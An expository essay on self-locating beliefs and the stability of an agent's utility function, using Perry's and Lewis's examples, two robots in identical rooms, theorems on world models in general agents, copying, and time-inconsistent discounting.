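# Self-locating beliefs and the stability of an agent's utility function

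## What does it mean for a world-model to leave out the agent's own position?

A self-locating belief is a belief about who one is, where one is or what time it is now. The simplest picture of a rational agent in decision theory, the study of rational choice, does without such beliefs. It has two parts. The agent's world-model represents what the world is like and how it changes, with probabilities over whatever possibilities remain open. Its utility function gives each outcome a number. To compare its options, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome under the option, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. If the outcomes are worlds, meaning complete ways that things might go from beginning to end, and v(w) is the utility of the world w, then the expected utility of an act a is

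EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) · v(w)

with the sum running over all the worlds that the agent considers possible. (Outcomes need not be worlds: AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, maximises a reward that arrives among its own inputs.)

Nothing in this formula marks a part of w as the agent, so two agents on opposite sides of the planet could share every probability and utility in it. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether such an agent could act on its goals at all, and the second is whether its utility function would stay the same if it moved, waited, lost track of the time or acquired a copy. The questions differ because an agent can know what it wants without knowing which act would bring it about, and can also know which act serves its goal even though the goal refers to different things in different places.

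### The shopper and the guidebook

The standard example comes from John Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, and he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

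It is hard to say what Perry learned. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was right. If we say he came to believe that John Perry was making a mess, that explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again contains "I". Any other description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in the store", has the same problem. Perry also imagines seeing a man with a torn sack in a mirror at the end of the aisle, failing to recognise himself, and thinking "he is making a mess". This belief is true and about the right person, but it would make him push his cart faster instead of stopping.

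Indexicals are words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry claims that some explanations of action contain an indexical that nothing else can replace. Philosophers still argue over whether action requires indexical thought, and in *Are There Essential Indexicals?* Perry (2022) continues to defend his claim.

The same thing happens with times and places. A professor knows that the department meeting starts at noon, but at noon he stays in his office until he realises that it starts now. Two lost campers believe everything in the same guidebook, yet they disagree about which lake they are standing beside. A world-model leaves out the agent's position in the same way if two agents could agree on everything in it, including every probability, and still disagree about where they are.

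Perry's own solution separates what a person believes from the state he is in when he believes it. The professor would express his state as "the meeting will begin" before noon, "the meeting is beginning" at noon, and "the meeting has begun" afterwards. He believes the same thing about noon throughout, but he has to change state to keep believing it. Rip Van Winkle woke up in the same belief states he had fallen asleep in twenty years earlier, and most of what he believed as a result was false.

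### Centred worlds

David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) gives an extreme example with two gods. Both know exactly which world they live in, so they know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before without having learned a new fact about the world.

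Lewis argues that the gods' picture of the world can be incomplete without being wrong. A portable map that omits the dot for "location of this map" misrepresents nothing, even though its owner cannot find out from it where he is, whereas a map that omits the railways misleads its reader. So a world-model that leaves out the agent's position may be flawless as a model of the world, and any trouble it causes comes from how the agent uses it.

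A more serious complaint is that such cases are contrived. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out, most people have some description that they take to fit only themselves, and they can use it to work out where they are from ordinary information. To rule this out, philosophers resort to gods with odd perspectives, mirror-image universes and pairs of amnesiacs with identical experiences. The complaint has some force for people but much less for computer programs, since anyone can run the same program twice on the same inputs.

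To represent what the gods are missing, Lewis used an idea that the philosopher W. V. Quine had illustrated with a cat. A dog is chasing the cat, which wants to be on the roof. Some possible worlds contain two cats just like it, one safe on a roof and the other in a dog's jaws. We can't say whether the cat wants or fears such a world until we specify which of the two it is. Quine suggested pairing a world with a marked point in it. This pair is called a centred world, and the marked point is its centre.

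Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, writes a centred world as (w,c), where w is the world and c the centre. A centre needs a time as well as an individual, because someone can know who he is without knowing what time it is. Lewis's insomniac knows that he will lie awake throughout the night of 13 February, and he knows everything he needs to know about himself as a person who lasts through time, but at 3:49 a.m. he still wonders what time it is.

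This notation makes the difference between information about the world and information about one's position exact. A proposition is a set of centred worlds. Milano calls it uncentred if, whenever it contains (w,c), it also contains (w,c′) for every other centre c′ in the same world, and centred otherwise. She gives the example of a sailor with a detailed digital map and a broken GPS. "Easter Island is 3,700 km from Lima" is uncentred because it holds wherever he is, while the truth of "I am at this point" depends on his position. Some philosophers object that ordinary possibilities would suffice if we described them carefully enough. Milano doubts this and adds that even a successful translation would often make the description far more complicated.

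According to Lewis, decision theory has to change "very little". One replaces worlds with centred worlds and assigns each a probability and a utility as before. His example is Perry's amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, either the one at Stanford, who must go downstairs to get out, or the one in the Widener library, who must go up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man, which makes eight possibilities. The world in which both men go down is good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad for him if he is in Widener. These two cases lie, as Lewis remarks, about 3,000 miles apart within a single world, so a utility function over worlds must assign them the same number.

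### Two kinds of utility

An indexical utility function, U(w,c), can assign different values to different centres c in the same world w. Most everyday wants have this form. Lewis, for example, looks forward to thinking "thank goodness that's over" once he has finished with graduate admissions for the year. He will be pleased then because of his position in time, since his discontented earlier self inhabits the same world, with the same chores on the same dates.

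An impersonal utility function, written v(w), depends only on what the world is like. Formally it looks like a special case of the indexical kind, in which U(w,c) = U(w,c′) for every pair of centres in every world, so that the centre can drop out. But a separate symbol is useful for worlds in which the agent doesn't exist. Nolan (2005) objects in *Selfless Desires* that Lewis's account misrepresents our desires about such worlds. Someone may care how things go in a world where she was never born, and no centre in that world is her. We can still give that world a value with v(w), but to use U(w,c) we would first have to decide whose position c is.

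Suppose two identical robots stand in two identical rooms, called North and South. Each room has a lamp and a lever that lights only that lamp. Both robots run the same program, receive the same inputs and have the same complete and correct world-model, which includes both rooms, both robots and the wiring. Neither can tell which room it is in.

Consider two goals that a designer might give them. The impersonal goal is "the North lamp lit and the South lamp dark". The indexical goal is "my lamp lit and the other dark". If an outcome that meets the goal is worth 1 and any other outcome 0, the utilities are these:

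| World | Impersonal goal, v(w) | Indexical goal, U(w,c), for the robot in North | Indexical goal, U(w,c), for the robot in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| North lit, South dark | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| North dark, South lit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both lit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with Lingens, there are four worlds and eight centred worlds. If the program is deterministic, the robots do the same thing and only the last two rows are possible. The first two rows therefore require some difference between the robots, such as each drawing its own random number.

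With the impersonal goal, both robots favour the same world, but neither knows whether its own lever helps, because pulling it is right in North and wrong in South. With the indexical goal, a robot knows that its lever lights "my lamp" even if it does not know its room. But the robots now favour different worlds, and a robot that does not know its room cannot tell which one it favours.

### Four meanings of "stable"

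Whether the robots have a stable utility function depends on what "stable" means. In the weakest sense, it means that both robots store the same formula in memory. They pass this test with either goal, because their memories are identical bit for bit.

A stronger requirement is that the agent rank worlds the same way at every position, so that if it prefers one world to another at centre c, it must also prefer that world at centre c′. Where chance is involved, the utilities at the two centres must also agree up to a change of zero point and unit, so that the agent takes the same gambles at both. The impersonal goal meets this requirement, but the indexical goal fails it because the first two rows of the table swap values between North and South.

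Whether two agents have the same formula is independent of whether they have the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with different goals, A who wants to lead and B who wants to follow, who both favour the worlds in which A leads and B follows. The robots share one goal but have different rankings. Rip Van Winkle's predicament with belief arises here for desire. An unchanged indexical formula can come to express a preference about different things, and keeping the old preference would require changing the formula.

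An agent's ranking of worlds can also stay constant when its utility is not purely impersonal. Suppose U(w,c) = v(w) + k(c), where k(c) is a bonus for occupying a certain position. A robot might care about the North lamp and also slightly prefer to be the robot in North. Its ranking of worlds is then the same in both rooms. Lewis thinks of a god who would like to be the one on the tallest mountain in the same way. This god wants something that a god indifferent to his own position does not, but he does not want the world to be any different.

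Dynamic consistency requires an agent's later choices to agree with what it earlier wanted itself to choose. Suppose that a robot with the indexical goal does know which room it is in, and that "my lamp" refers to the lamp in whichever room the robot occupies when it consults the formula. On Monday it is in North, and it knows that someone will move it to South overnight and that only the state of the lamps on Tuesday evening counts. It therefore wants the South lamp to stay dark, and wants itself to leave the lever alone on Tuesday. But on Tuesday "my lamp" means the South lamp, so the robot pulls the lever, even though the formula in its memory has not changed. There would be no conflict if the designer had defined "my lamp" as the lamp in the room where the robot ends up. A constant ranking of worlds does not guarantee dynamic consistency either, because choices also depend on probabilities,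 which change with what the agent learns or forgets.

An agent is reflectively stable if, given the power to rewrite itself, it would choose to keep its present goals and way of deciding. The Monday robot fails this test too, since it would do well to replace "my lamp" with "the North lamp" before the move. The robot therefore keeps the same formula throughout but lacks the other three kinds of stability.

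An agent can also pass the first three tests and fail only this one. If a bystander credibly offers to light the North lamp and darken the South one on condition that a robot with the impersonal goal erases that goal, then erasing it is what best serves the goal. The pressure there comes from outside, but it can also come from the agent's design. *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation. The essay classes this agent as not reflectively consistent because it refuses to pay in the Counterfactual Mugger, a thought experiment where paying looks worthwhile before a coin toss and pointless after it. The agent's rule for whom to care about never changes, and the agent would have reason to delete that rule even before its first observation.

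## Can an agent act on its goals without representing where it is?

The two robots want the North lamp lit and the South lamp dark. They know how both levers work, but neither knows whether to pull its own lever because it doesn't know where it is. The main argument that agents need to represent their own position generalises from cases like this one.

The argument starts from an agent's options. A robot can send the command "pull" to its own arm, but it can't directly choose the event "the North robot pulls its lever". To compare pulling with waiting, it needs the probability of each world given each command, the term P(w | a) in the expected utility formula. Its world-model includes the facts that the North lamp lights if the robot in North pulls and that the South lamp lights if the robot in South pulls. But to use either fact, the robot has to know which of the two robots in the model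 will move when it sends the command. If nothing in the robot determines this, P(w | a) is undefined, and even a goal that ranks every possible world isn't enough to select a command.

Suppose that each robot draws its own random numbers and expects the other to pull with probability 1/2. Let p be the probability that a robot assigns to being in North. If it is in North, pulling achieves the goal whenever the South robot waits, which happens half the time, and waiting never achieves it. If it is in South, the two acts swap places. So

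EU(pull) = p/2

EU(wait) = (1 − p)/2

and the robot should pull if p is above 1/2 and wait if p is below it. The utility of each world is the same for every p, so the robot's ranking of worlds stays put as it becomes more confident about its room. Only the best act changes. One could say that a robot with no evidence should set p to 1/2, but this is already a belief about its own position, and it leaves the two acts tied.

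The argument covers only goals for which the right act depends on where the agent is. If the robots wanted both lamps lit, each should pull wherever it was, and p would make no difference. For many practical goals, though, the right act does depend on position. Someone who wants to reach the station, for example, has to turn left from one street and right from another.

Lewis's two gods face the same problem as the robots. Lewis suggests that each god might not know which of the two he is because he sees every part of the world equally perfectly, and so can't recognise a perspective as his own. Suppose both gods want the people below to receive manna and no thunderbolts. The god on the tallest mountain should then throw and the god on the coldest should stop, but neither can work out which to do from his knowledge of the world. However, a god who knows exactly which world he lives in already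 knows what both gods will do, which seems to leave him nothing to decide. This doesn't matter for Lewis's purposes, because he was writing about knowledge, but an argument about action should assume that the gods know everything except what they are about to throw.

Ismael (2011), in *Précis of The Situated Self*, compares a mind to a person navigating with a map. The agent carries an internal model of the world, including causes and other people, and marks its own place in it with something like the red dot on a map. The model separates the way the world is from the agent's own situation, which becomes a free parameter. An agent walking across town then only has to move the dot, whereas if it stored every fact about the town relative to its own position, it would have to revise all of them at each step. Ismael treats modelling oneself as one strategy among several. Simpler systems turn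 stimulation into behaviour through sensorimotor loops.

Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, make the stronger claim that an agent with an inner model can't act on it without representing where it is in that model. They distinguish cued representations, which stand for something present, from detached ones, which can stand for something absent. A chicken has a cued representation when it sees a certain silhouette in the sky and takes it for a hawk. A chimpanzee has a detached one when it leaves a termite hill to find a twig, planning to strip off the leaves and fish for termites with it. An animal's detached representations together make up its inner world, where it can try out actions and compare their results before acting.

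But Brinck and Gärdenfors argue that an agent with only detached representations could not plan or act, because these do not relate to any particular setting. You may know that Liz Taylor has to be at the dentist at noon on 1 April, but you won't keep the appointment unless you also know that you are Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April. They also discuss rats in mazes. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman collected evidence that rats can find optimal paths through mazes, which is hard to explain unless they have something like a map. Brinck and Gärdenfors infer that the rat must also represent its present location on the map, since otherwise it would not know where to start its route. Tolman's results support the map, but the case for the represented location rests on the same kind of reasoning as the case for the robots' p. The rat need not imagine being somewhere else, and a representation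 of this kind may only point to the location without describing it.

### Position in the wiring

If a mere pointer is enough, it is hard to say when an agent has one. In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry imagines people in a place he calls Z-land, who never travel or hear from anyone elsewhere. When one of them sees rain and says "it is raining", the others close their windows. Their words and actions concern the weather in Z-land, although they have no name for the place and don't need one. They would need some way to represent Z-land only if they began to deal with the weather in other places too.

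A designer could treat the robots in the same way. If one robot will always work in North and the other always in South, the designer can wire the first to pull its lever and the second to leave its lever alone. The North lamp lights and the South lamp stays dark. Each robot's position is implicit in its wiring, and neither robot contains anything that stands for a room. This stops working when the designer wants to load one program into both robots, or to move a robot from one room to the other. The right act then varies while the program stays the same, so something else in the robot has to vary with the room. An agent therefore needs to represent its position only when one model is used in many contexts.

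Teller, in *Robots, Action, and the Essential Indexical*, tests how much wiring can do when the context does change. His robots, each a different colour, move around a grid with mirrors on every side, so each robot can see all of them, including itself. Every robot reads every message on a board that displays instructions such as "Red robot: move to B5". In one version, each robot has a register containing the name of its colour and obeys messages that name that colour. In another version, the robot has no register, so it stamps its feet, looks for the robot that is stamping, and checks that robot's colour against the message. A robot can also find its own square this way and calculate a route from there. If the board announces that the red robot is trailing sugar from a torn bag, the red robot patches its bag and the others carry on.

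Teller's robots process only third-person descriptions, so he concludes that cases like Perry's do not by themselves show that action requires indexicals. His argument succeeds against the need for the word "I", but the robots still have the equivalent of a mark on the map. The register contains "red" in the red robot and "green" in the green one, so its content varies with the robot, just as a mark would. A robot that stamps its feet is finding out where it is, and Teller calls this self-location. He even suggests that the robot could draw a red circle on its map around the square where it saw the stamping.

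The stamping also relies on the robots looking different and on only one of them moving at a time. Neither condition holds for the robots in North and South. If they ran Teller's routine, both would stamp at the same moment, and a robot watching both rooms would see two identical robots stamping.

A symbol's effect on action depends on how it connects to the rest of the robot. *The roots of self-awareness*, by Anderson and Perlis, illustrates this with an imaginary robot called JP-B4, which is leaking oil. It has a rule that anything leaking oil needs repair, and a repair routine, which is to find the thing, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. If someone adds the belief "I am leaking oil" to its memory, JP-B4 looks for something called "I" and most likely reports that it can't find it. If the designer changes the routine so that the name "JP-B4" makes the robot drive itself to the shop,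 the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" has the effect that Perry's "I am making a mess" had on him, even though the robot still can't act on beliefs about "I". Anderson and Perlis conclude that the special symbol is whichever one connects in the right way to the parts that produce action.

They also describe what goes wrong when several agents share information without such a symbol. In their example, each robot in a search-and-rescue team has direct access to the perceptions and beliefs of all the others. JP-B4 sees a train rushing towards it and has to run, while KQ-C5 has to keep still to avoid a prowling tiger. If they pool these beliefs without recording whose they are, JP-B4 may stand still in front of the train while KQ-C5 runs from the tiger. A single robot could leave its position implicit in what it sees, but a shared store has to record that the train is approaching JP-B4. JP-B4 also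 has to treat that name differently from the other robots' names.

### The action inventory

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the whole line of argument in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first imagine a god who makes things happen just by thinking them. When the god thinks "the door is closed", the door closes. He seems able to act intentionally without any idea of where he is, or even of himself.

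Most agents need to act as well as think, so Cappelen and Dever give each agent an inventory of available actions. Suppose Mike's trousers are on fire. Mike and his friend Andy both believe this, and both want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike does so and Andy doesn't. The traditional explanation is that only Mike believes "my trousers are on fire". According to Cappelen and Dever, the two men differ in what they can do. Only Mike can directly make Mike roll, while Andy can at most shout at him. They explain each man's behavior by his beliefs and desires about Mike and his abilities, without appealing to any first-person belief.

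Several philosophers have objected. Stephan Torre, who defends Lewis's kind of content in *In Defense of De Se Content* (2018), and Dilip Ninan doubt that explanations of this sort will work for every human action and every description of it. Matthew Babb, in *The Essential Indexicality of Intentional Action* (2016), grants that Perry's examples fail to prove the point but still argues that intentional action is essentially indexical. José Luis Bermúdez also defends the traditional view, in *Yes, Essential Indexicals Really Are Essential* (2017). Defenders of that view could also fall back on a claim about human beings, who might be unable to act without self-locating beliefs even if the god could. The question would then be partly one for psychology.

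We can use the robots to test whether the inventory brings the position back in. Suppose first that the inventory is a list the agent consults. The robot in North needs "the North robot pulls its lever" on its list, and the robot in South needs "the South robot pulls its lever". Anyone who read a robot's list could then tell which room it was in, so the list marks the robot's position, as the red dot does. These robots also can't have different lists, because their memories are identical.

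Suppose the inventory is only a fact about what the agent can do, and the agent doesn't need to represent it. Both robots then conclude that the North robot should pull and the South robot should wait, and both send this conclusion to their arms. For this to work, the arm in North has to respond to an instruction about the North robot, and the arm in South has to ignore it, but identical arms would either both respond or both do nothing. The robot in South can't pull the North lever, but this doesn't help, because if it tries, it will only pull the lever in front of it, which spoils the outcome for both.

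Cappelen and Dever's god avoids the difficulty because his thoughts act on the door itself, wherever he is. The robots could act like him if the designer gave each lever a radio receiver and a name. Either robot could then send "North lever, pull" without knowing which room it was in. So Cappelen and Dever are right that acting on a goal does not always require representing one's own position, since an agent's commands can name the objects they affect. But when a command affects whatever is in front of the agent, the inventory has to contain the agent's position or depend on it.

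A second problem for the inventory is agents who don't know what they can do. Perry wanted the shopper with the torn sack to stop making a mess, and he was able to rearrange the sack throughout his search of the supermarket. When he realised that he was that shopper, his behaviour changed even though his abilities did not. Cappelen and Dever can reply that this is an ordinary case of failing to recognise one thing under two descriptions. They give a parallel story in which the discovery doesn't involve "I". A shopper looks for "CK" to tell him he is making a mess, and keeps passing Superman without a word until he realises that Superman is CK.

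The parallel shows that ignorance of an identity can block action. But when the searcher works out that Superman is Clark Kent, he can speak to him because he already knows how to turn towards the man in front of him. Perry had to link his own hands to the shopper he was looking for. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly replies that Perry's new belief is of a distinctive type even if one treats it as an old belief under a new guise. JP-B4 suggests that the belief is distinctive because one of the names in an agent's memory has to set the agent's own motors going. Learning that two names belong to the same thing won't help unless one of them already does this.

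### What general agents must have learned

The agents in the arguments so far were given a world-model. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) proves that an agent capable of a wide enough range of goals must have learned one. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can reach each state from every other and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far. It counts as capable if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

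The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices. Someone gives the agent an either-or goal. It may start with action L, in which case it succeeds if doing a in s leads to s′ at most k times in a series of attempts. Or it may start with action R, in which case it succeeds if this happens more than k times. A capable agent tends to choose whichever is likelier. It should start with R when k is small and with L when k is large, so the value of k at which it switches reveals roughly how often a in s leads to s′. Writing P for the true probability, the error of the estimate is at most

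√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 1/2, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, for example, this is about 0.075. The result does not extend to agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover any part of the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

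The theorem assumes that the agent observes the complete state of the environment at every step. If the agent's location is part of that state, the agent receives it as an input, so the theorem does not show whether the agent would have to work out or remember where it is. The model that the proof recovers gives the probability of s′ when this agent does a in s, so it already contains the link between command and consequence that the two robots lack. The theorem could apply to them only if the room were part of the state and each robot observed it. Otherwise the same command in the same state would light the North lamp for one robot and the South lamp for the other. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it observed only part of the state.

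When an agent's observations are incomplete, the current observation is not enough for choosing well. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) explains that a belief over hidden states given the history of observations and actions, P(s | h), is sufficient. If the hidden part of the state is the agent's location, this is a self-locating belief, and the robots' p is the simplest example.

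However, a belief that suffices for acting well may not be necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of the state and may act at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. This holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The proof doesn't require the agent to know how to navigate between these states, because the goals refer to the real states and set no time limit. After its first action, the agent can wander at random and will eventually have done a in s as often as the goal requires. It needs to know P(s′ | s, a) only to choose between L and R at the start. As Cifuentes points out, such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so.

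One of his examples has two states that look alike and a third that is the goal. To reach the goal from the first state, the agent has to take one action there and a different one in the second state. An agent that always does the same thing when it sees the same thing will never arrive, whereas one that picks its actions at random arrives eventually with probability 1. The robots could also act at random. Suppose that both can see both lamps, that the lamps go out after each failed round, and that the robots stop once only the North lamp is lit. If each pulls with probability 1/2, they succeed in a quarter of the rounds and need four rounds on average, while robots that knew their rooms would need one. So an agent can make up for not knowing where it is by trying things at random, if it has plenty of time and its mistakes are reversible. Cifuentes notes that his theorem might fail if the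 agent also had to be quick.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows when an agent must remember evidence about its position to do well. Suppose a robot passes a sign on its way into a room and can't see it afterwards. Signs reading "North" and "South" are equally common, and one in ten is wrong. The robot has to bet on whether its lever will light the North lamp. The best bet is yes after a "North" sign and no after a "South" sign, and each wins 90% of the time. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish the two signs has to bet the same way after both. Whatever mixture of yes and no it uses, it wins half its bets on average, which is 44% less than it could have won. A robot with a smaller shortfall must therefore remember something about the sign. Nayebi proves general results of this kind, in which an agent with a low average loss must have a memory that distinguishes histories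 that lead to different futures.

These results apply only to distinctions that the agent's goals depend on. A robot that only wants both lamps lit can forget the sign without doing any worse. The results also apply only when the histories differ. The two robots in North and South have received the same inputs since they were switched on, so neither could work out which room it is in, even with a perfect memory.

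## Does a goal about "me" or "now" stay the same when the agent moves, waits or is copied?

If the two robots had the goal "my lamp lit and the other dark", they would store the same formula but want different worlds, even if they learned which rooms they were in. Their utility function U(w,c) depends on both a world w and a centre c, so fixing different centres can give different functions of worlds. In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, a commenter compares a goal about oneself to a file offset, a number that tells a computer how far into its storage to look for something. The number still leads to the same data if the computer is moved to another building, but it leads to something else on a computer with different files. Likewise, a goal about "me" stays the same when the agent moves, because "me" still refers to that agent, but a goal about "here" changes because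 "here" refers to a new place. Copying the agent puts the same formula at two centres, so "me" refers to a different agent in each copy.

### When all positions agree

An agent wants the same things everywhere only if it ranks lotteries, meaning gambles that give each world a certain probability, the same way at every centre. Ranking the worlds themselves in the same order is not enough. Suppose a robot values three worlds at 0, 1 and 10 when it is in North, and at 0, 9 and 10 when it is in South. The order is the same in both rooms. But if the robot must choose between the middle world for certain and a coin toss between the other two, its choice depends on the room. The coin toss is worth 5 on average, so the robot takes it in North and takes the middle world in South.

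All centres rank all lotteries alike only if the utility function has the form

U(w,c) = a(c)·v(w) + b(c), with a(c) > 0

Here v is a single impersonal utility function shared by every centre. At each centre c, a(c) sets the unit and b(c) sets the zero point, so the centres' utility scales differ only in the way Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The reason is that an agent's choices among lotteries determine its utility function except for the unit and the zero point. Take a bad world w₀ and a good world w₁. For any world w that ranks between them, there is a probability q(w) at which the agent is indifferent between having w for certain and a lottery that yields w₁ with probability q(w) and w₀ otherwise. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives

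U(w,c) = U(w₀,c) + q(w)·[U(w₁,c) − U(w₀,c)]

If all centres rank lotteries alike, q(w) is the same at every centre and can serve as v(w). The bracket is then a(c), which is positive because w₁ is better than w₀ at every centre, and U(w₀,c) is b(c). The same method works for worlds outside the range between w₀ and w₁, with a different world in the middle. Conversely, if U has this form, the expected utility of any lottery at c is a(c) times its expected v plus b(c), so all centres rank lotteries alike. The utility function of the robot with the three worlds does not have this form, because q for the middle world is 0.1 in North and 0.9 in South.

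The robots with the indexical goal fail more badly, because they rank the two worlds with one lamp lit in opposite orders, so no single v can match both rankings. They still agree in part. Both are indifferent between having both lamps lit and having both dark, and both would prefer a coin toss between the two worlds with one lamp lit to either of these.

A goal can also fail the condition without being selfish. Amartya Sen describes a garden party guest who would be delighted if the host gave them the most comfortable chair, but who won't rush to take it. Sen concludes that preferences can depend on who does the choosing. Ferrante (2008), in *“Chooser dependant” preferences, and attitudes de se*, argues that this dependence is part of what the guest wants. Some of the dependence is impersonal, because taking a chair and receiving one are different events. But Ferrante imagines that Sen,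 who won the 1998 Nobel prize in economics, would welcome "the 1998 Nobel prize winner takes the best chair" and feel uneasy about "I take the best chair". He classes the second attitude as *de se*, Lewis's term for attitudes to oneself as oneself.

Ferrante's only evidence is his sense of what a polite person would feel, but the pattern is easy to recognise. If two guests with the same polite manners stand in front of one good chair, each prefers that the other take it, so they want opposite outcomes.

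### Copying

Wei Dai, who wrote *Where do selfish values come from?*, gives a case in the same discussion that makes the conflict easy to calculate. An agent that cares only about its own pleasure is about to be copied. Afterwards one copy, the chooser, will have two options. Option A gives the chooser 1 unit of pleasure, and option B gives the other copy 2 units.

How the agent sees these options beforehand depends on how it divides its concern between the copies. If s is the chooser's share and 1 − s is the other copy's, then

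value of A = s

value of B = 2(1 − s)

With equal shares, A is worth 1/2 and B is worth 1, so the agent wants the chooser to pick B. But to the chooser, "me" means only itself, so its s is 1 and it picks A. Dai concludes that before copying, such an agent would want to turn itself into some other kind of agent. With equal shares, the change would be worth half a unit to it.

An agent normally wants its later self to act on what it learns. Someone who plans to take an umbrella if it rains, for example, is glad in advance that she will look out of the window. The chooser also changes its mind after learning something, namely that it is the chooser, but Dai's agent would prefer it to ignore this discovery. From its earlier standpoint, the agent might turn out to be the other copy, and the chooser's decision matters to it in that case too.

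The conflict depends on the agent's attitude to its copies. It disappears if s is at least 2/3, as it would be for someone who regarded the chooser as their real continuation and the other copy as a stranger. Such a difference is hard to justify if the copies wake up in identical rooms and neither has a better claim to be the original. If both copies must choose, each gains a unit by picking A whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 unit each when they could have had 2 each.

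### Waiting

A goal about "now" can produce the same conflict within a single agent. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of any reward by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay measured in days. It can have either 10 units on day 5 or 15 units on day 6.

| Day on which the agent compares them | 10 units on day 5 | 15 units on day 6 | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | 15/7 ≈ 2.14 | 15 units |
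| Day 3 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 | 15/4 = 3.75 | 15 units |
| Day 4 | 10/2 = 5 | 15/3 = 5 | Neither |
| Day 5 | 10/1 = 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 | 10 units |

Between day 0 and day 5, the agent learns nothing about the rewards and its stored discount formula stays the same, but the relative weight of the two days changes. On day 0, a unit of reward on day 6 counts for 6/7 as much as a unit on day 5, and by day 5 it counts for only half as much. The agent prefers the larger reward only while this ratio is above 10/15.

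People make similar switches. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but thirty days later would take $100 immediately over $110 the next day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who always plans to save for retirement but spends the money on one more indulgence whenever the time comes to save it.

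Lattimore and Hutter's later paper, *General Time Consistent Discounting* (2013), proves when an agent can avoid this. Write d_k(t) for the weight that the agent gives at time k to a reward at time t. The agent's plans are consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α_k such that

d_k(t) = α_k·d_1(t) for all t ≥ k

So the weights may shrink or grow over time, as long as they all change by the same factor. This is the earlier condition on U(w,c) with times as centres. The factor α_k corresponds to a(c), and rewards from before time k belong in b(c), since they are the same in every world that is still possible. In the proof, which is also similar, the agent chooses between a smaller reward at one time and a larger one at another. The reward sizes at which it is indifferent determine the ratio between its weights, and a consistent agent must have the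 same ratio whenever it chooses.

If the weights depend only on the delay, the condition allows only geometric discounting, in which the agent multiplies by the same factor γ for each day of delay. The economist Robert Strotz proved a version of this in 1955. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) explains that any other discounting by delay produces plans that are optimal only as judged when the agent makes them. Geometric discounters can still be impatient. With γ = 0.9 the agent prefers 15 units on every day in the table, and with γ = 0.5 it prefers 10 units on every day.

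An agent whose weights depend on the date can have any pattern of weights. If the agent in the table permanently gave day 5 a weight of 1/6 and day 6 a weight of 1/7, it would always prefer the 15 units. This is the same repair as replacing "my lamp" with "the North lamp".

Without a repair, an agent can do very badly. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. The agent gives equal weight to the current step and the next one and ignores later steps, so it always plans to stop at the next step and never collects anything. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 stops at the third step.

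An agent that knows its weights will change can do better by treating its future selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent can take 4 units at the first step and end the game, or take 1 unit and continue. If it continues, it chooses at the second step between 3 units immediately and 1 unit followed by 3 more at the third step. Its weights for the three steps are initially 2, 1 and 2, so taking the 4 units is worth 8, while continuing is worth 5 if it later takes the 3 units immediately and 9 if it waits. But at the second step its weights for the last two steps will be 3 and 1, so it will take the 3 units immediately. The agent foresees that continuing would get it 5 rather than the 9 it prefers, so it takes the 4 units at the first step.

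Small inconsistencies do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its first-step preferences, is at most the sum of certain differences between the weights it uses at different times. Rounding errors in a geometric discount, for instance, can't make an agent lose a great deal by procrastinating forever. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIµ Implementation*, reproduced several theoretical results about discounting with simulated agents in a simple environment.

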